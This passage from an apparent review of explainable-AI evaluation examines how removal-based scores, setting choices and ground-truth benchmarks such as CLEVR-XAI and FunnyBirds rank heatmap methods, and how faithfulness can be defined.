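| AOPC, most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| AOPC, least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Researchers often consider ratings unreliable when alpha is below 0.65, and every score was well below that. An alpha of 0.48 means that the rankings from different images differed about half as much as random rankings would. Leaving out the edge detector lowered alpha to 0.37, so some of the agreement was only that the edge detector did badly.

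An average ranking can be correct even when alpha is low. Suppose method P beats method Q by 0.02 on 60% of the images and loses by 0.02 on the rest. Over 10,000 images, P's average lead is almost certainly real, but anyone who assumes that P has the better heatmap for a given image will be wrong 40% of the time.

Comparing images to raters is also imperfect, because two psychologists who assess the same patient should agree, whereas one method may really be more faithful on frogs and another on lorries. Alpha can't separate such differences from unreliable scoring. Some of the disagreement does seem to be due to chance, since with most-relevant-first removal alpha rose with the number of pixels removed and fell when the fill was random.

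Tomsett and colleagues next checked whether the scores agree by correlating them across images for each heatmap method. AOPC with the mean colour and AOPC with random colours correlated at 0.57 to 0.77, but AOPC and faithfulness correlated at only 0.00 to 0.34. AOPC values from the two removal orders should correlate negatively if they agree, because a high value is good in one order and bad in the other. Instead, they correlated positively for every method, up to 0.77 for SHAP.

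These correlations probably reflect the images as much as the heatmaps. If the network's output for an image collapses whichever pixels are removed, that image gets a high AOPC in both orders. This may also explain why AOPC tended to rise and fall on the same images whichever method made the heatmaps (average correlations of 0.47 to 0.67). Tomsett and colleagues consider this consistency a strength of the score. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) argue in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* that a score with this property could identify images or classes that are hard for a network. But a tester could find fragile images by removing random pixels, without any heatmap.

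Different versions of the test can also agree on a misleading ranking. With least-relevant-first removal, both fills ranked the methods in the same order, but the top two were the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition. The edge detector, which doesn't use the network, gives low scores to large plain areas, and filling those with the mean colour removes little that the network relies on.

These results all come from one small network. Tomsett and colleagues present them as an illustration that scores can be unreliable, and advise testers to run the same checks on their own models and data.

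### Choosing the settings to choose the winner

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, took the role of an attacker and looked for combinations of settings common in published papers that changed the result. They used three fills (uniform noise, Gaussian noise and blur), three step sizes, and heatmap scores with or without normalization, for a total of 18 combinations. They compared LRP, gradient saliency and KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, by the area under the most-relevant-first curve, where lower is better.

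On MNIST, changing only the fill was enough to move LRP from last place to first:

| Heatmap method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

They then searched for the settings that most favoured one chosen method over the other two. The next table shows which method scored best under the standard settings and after each search.

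| Data set | Standard settings | Search for LRP | Search for saliency | Search for KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | LRP | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

On the X-rays, any of the three methods could win. On ImageNet, saliency always won, but the search for KernelSHAP cut saliency's lead from 3% to less than 1%, which a paper could easily present as a tie.

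Wickstrøm and colleagues also chose the best settings for each method separately. They report improvements of up to 130%, but the largest fall in their table, from 23.28 to 4.23 for saliency on the X-rays, is 82%. Even that probably overstates the effect of the settings. The scores appear to be sums over the removal steps, so doubling the step size would roughly halve a score even if the curve kept its shape. Changes in which method ranks first are better evidence, because all the methods in a comparison share the same settings.

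Their remedy is the Mean Resilience Rank, which averages a method's place over every combination of settings:

$$r_m = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \frac{R_m(a)}{M}$$

Here $A$ is the set of combinations, $M$ is the number of methods, and $R_m(a)$ is 0 if method $m$ has the lowest score under combination $a$, 1 if it has the next lowest, and so on. With three methods, a method that comes first under 12 of the 18 combinations and last under the other six gets 0.22. Over all four data sets, LRP got 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41.

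On ImageNet, LRP has a better mean rank than saliency (0.26 against 0.41), which is hard to reconcile with saliency winning all four ImageNet comparisons in the table above. LRP must have done better under many of the other combinations, or one of the tables contains an error. The reported zero spread in LRP's ImageNet rank can't be right, because a method that always held the same place would have a mean rank of 0, 0.33 or 0.67.

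Averaging also still requires someone to choose which settings to include. Two of the three fills are noise, so a method that does well with noise has an advantage in the average. Adding two more kinds of blur could change which method wins. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set of settings could make manipulation easier, and that the ranks depend on which methods are compared.

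The choice of score also affects the tuning of heatmap methods. One variant of LRP has a parameter, $\gamma$, that gives extra weight to positive contributions. Raising it makes heatmaps smoother but more alike across classes. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* picked the best $\gamma$ under each of three scores, using 100 images per data set. The pixel-flipping score used the curve over the first 5% of pixels removed, with inpainting to replace them. Entropy measured how widely a heatmap spreads its relevance, and the paper's own score rewarded heatmaps that are free of noise but still differ between classes.

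| Score | Best $\gamma$, ImageNet | Best $\gamma$, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Entropy | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| The paper's own score | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The value selected using pixel-flipping on ImageNet is the one the paper uses elsewhere to illustrate heatmaps that hardly distinguish between classes. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a test that follows one class probably does little to penalise such heatmaps. However, all three scores ranked SmoothGrad last among four methods on MNIST.

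### Images whose relevant parts are known

To find out which ranking is right, a tester needs images in which the relevant region is known in advance. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions about them, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. For that question, the heatmap should highlight the sphere and not the background, which holds no information.

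They scored heatmaps in two ways without changing the image. Mass accuracy is the share of a heatmap's total relevance that falls on the target object. Rank accuracy is the share of the $K$ highest-scored pixels that lie on the object, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the object. If the sphere covers 500 pixels and 400 of the top 500 are on the sphere, the rank accuracy is 0.8. On simple questions, which concern a single object, the mass accuracies were as follows.

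| Heatmap method | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.49 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 |

Grad-CAM and deconvolution did worst of all.

Arras and colleagues ran no removal test on this network, so their results can only be compared with earlier removal tests on other networks. The first removal test on photographs also ranked LRP highest, but it ranked deconvolution second, well ahead of gradient saliency, whereas here deconvolution was behind. ROAR rated VarGrad far above Integrated Gradients, and here the order was reversed. The top method therefore matched in one of the two removal tests, and the differences could come from the networks, the images or the versions of the methods.

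Scores depend heavily on which variant of each method is tested. Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each and reported the one that did best on the benchmark itself. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with a baseline in the mean colour, but only 0.27 with the usual black one. LRP did very poorly when one of its standard rules was applied in every layer, so it led with a well-chosen variant. Samek, a co-author of the study, is also one of LRP's inventors.

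The objection to scoring heatmaps against an object's outline is weaker here than for photographs, since the grey surface carries no information and the network answered 98% of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues also repeated the comparison using only questions about colour, which the network can only answer from the object, and the results barely changed. But the outline doesn't indicate which part of the object the network used, so a heatmap with all its relevance on the wrong half would still get the top score.

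In *FunnyBirds* (2023), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, who later proposed the single-deletion score for photographs, removed parts of an image without leaving a hole. They generated cartoon birds with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. These parts can be combined in 2,592 ways, and 50 of the combinations serve as species. To remove the beak, the program draws the same bird again without it. The training images included birds with missing parts, so such images were not new to the network.

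One of their checks uses what the designers know about the species. If only one species has a certain tail, the tail alone is enough to identify it. A good heatmap should mark at least one set of parts that is enough to identify the species. Another check is a single-deletion test, which removes one part of the bird at a time and avoids the unfamiliar images that make other removal tests hard to interpret.

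Every heatmap method did poorly on the second check. They often found the important parts but not their relative importance. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may be at fault, or that one number per part may be too simple a summary of the network, but the results don't show which explanation is right.

Integrated Gradients had the best average score across all their checks among the methods that work on any network. But in Møller and colleagues' pixel-removal results on ImageNet, RISE beats Integrated Gradients when averaged over the same three kinds of network (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer). This may be because RISE makes coarse heatmaps, while some bird parts, such as the eye, are small. Taking absolute values slightly lowered the score of Integrated Gradients on the birds, although absolute values had done better in earlier pixel-level tests. The order of methods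 also changed from one network to another, as it does in removal tests on photographs.

Fresz and colleagues use real photographs but arrange four of them in a grid, so that they know where the relevance should fall. Two photographs show the target class and two show other classes. The score is the share of positive relevance that falls on the two target-class photographs, and an uninformative heatmap scores about 0.5. This avoids cartoon images, but the objection about unfamiliar inputs still applies, because a network trained on single photographs has never processed a grid.

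### An error to remove or a question to settle

Wickstrøm and colleagues treat disagreement as a weakness in the measurement and average over settings to reduce it. The symmetric relevance gain, which combines the two removal orders, was also meant to give a score that stays the same when the settings change. On this view, faithfulness is a single quantity that better-engineered tests will measure more accurately.

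Shanklin and colleagues disagree. They hold that "faithfulness" leaves several things open, and that different scores fill them in differently. They write each score in one form:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega; s)\right]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the input and $s$ the model's output for the class. The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs $\omega$ the tester compares with the original, $\ell$ determines which response counts in the explanation's favour, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results.

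| Score | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC | Top-ranked regions removed, in growing sets | The output falls | Average |
| Insertion | Only top-ranked regions visible, in growing sets | The output is high | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | The fall tracks the sum of the heatmap's scores | Correlation |
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The heatmap's scores predict the change in output | Average squared error |

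Tomsett and colleagues found that their faithfulness score correlated weakly with AOPC, because the two measure different things. Their score resembles the correlation in the third row, with one pixel replaced at a time, and depends on the sizes of the heatmap's scores. AOPC removes pixels cumulatively and depends only on the order of the scores. Two versions of AOPC that differ only in the fill correlated much better with each other.

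Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement. People may have different ideas of what faithfulness is, define the same idea precisely in different ways, or measure the same precisely defined quantity with different errors. They attribute most of the disagreement between scores to the second source, mainly because an explanation can be accurate only if it includes a definite claim, and a heatmap doesn't include one. A reader can take a heatmap as a prediction of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a set of regions that are enough for the decision.

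They illustrate the choice with loan refusals. Creditors in the United States must state the principal reasons for turning down an applicant. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley values, measured against an approved applicant. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

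The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally, so the first two factors get 2 each. A notice with two reasons then names the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the credit-use figure were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Scoring each factor by the effect of changing it alone would fix this case but fail when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so both score zero. Shanklin and colleagues don't say which rule is right, but they argue that the purpose of the notice has to justify the choice. They think this purpose also favours comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval threshold rather than with an ideal customer.

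The loan example is convincing, because an applicant could tell apart the questions the two rules are used to answer. One of their more general arguments is weaker. They say measurement error can't explain the differences between scores, because their common form reproduces each score exactly. But two faulty thermometers also each follow an exact formula while measuring the same temperature badly, so a common form can't show whether two scores have the same target.

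Their account also fits some disagreements better than others. The two removal orders answer different questions, but it is much harder to think of a user who needs to know about 14-pixel steps rather than 28-pixel steps, or uniform noise rather than Gaussian noise. If the winning method changes with those settings, the test is unreliable. Shanklin and colleagues allow that some choices, such as the reference used to remove features, could fall on either side of this distinction. They also leave out tests that retrain the network.

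The two views therefore imply that whether to average ranks depends on the setting. Averaging over step sizes or kinds of noise is reasonable, because nobody has a reason to prefer one. But averaging over removal orders, or over an approved applicant and an ideal one, mixes answers to separate questions, and the result may not be useful to anyone asking either question.
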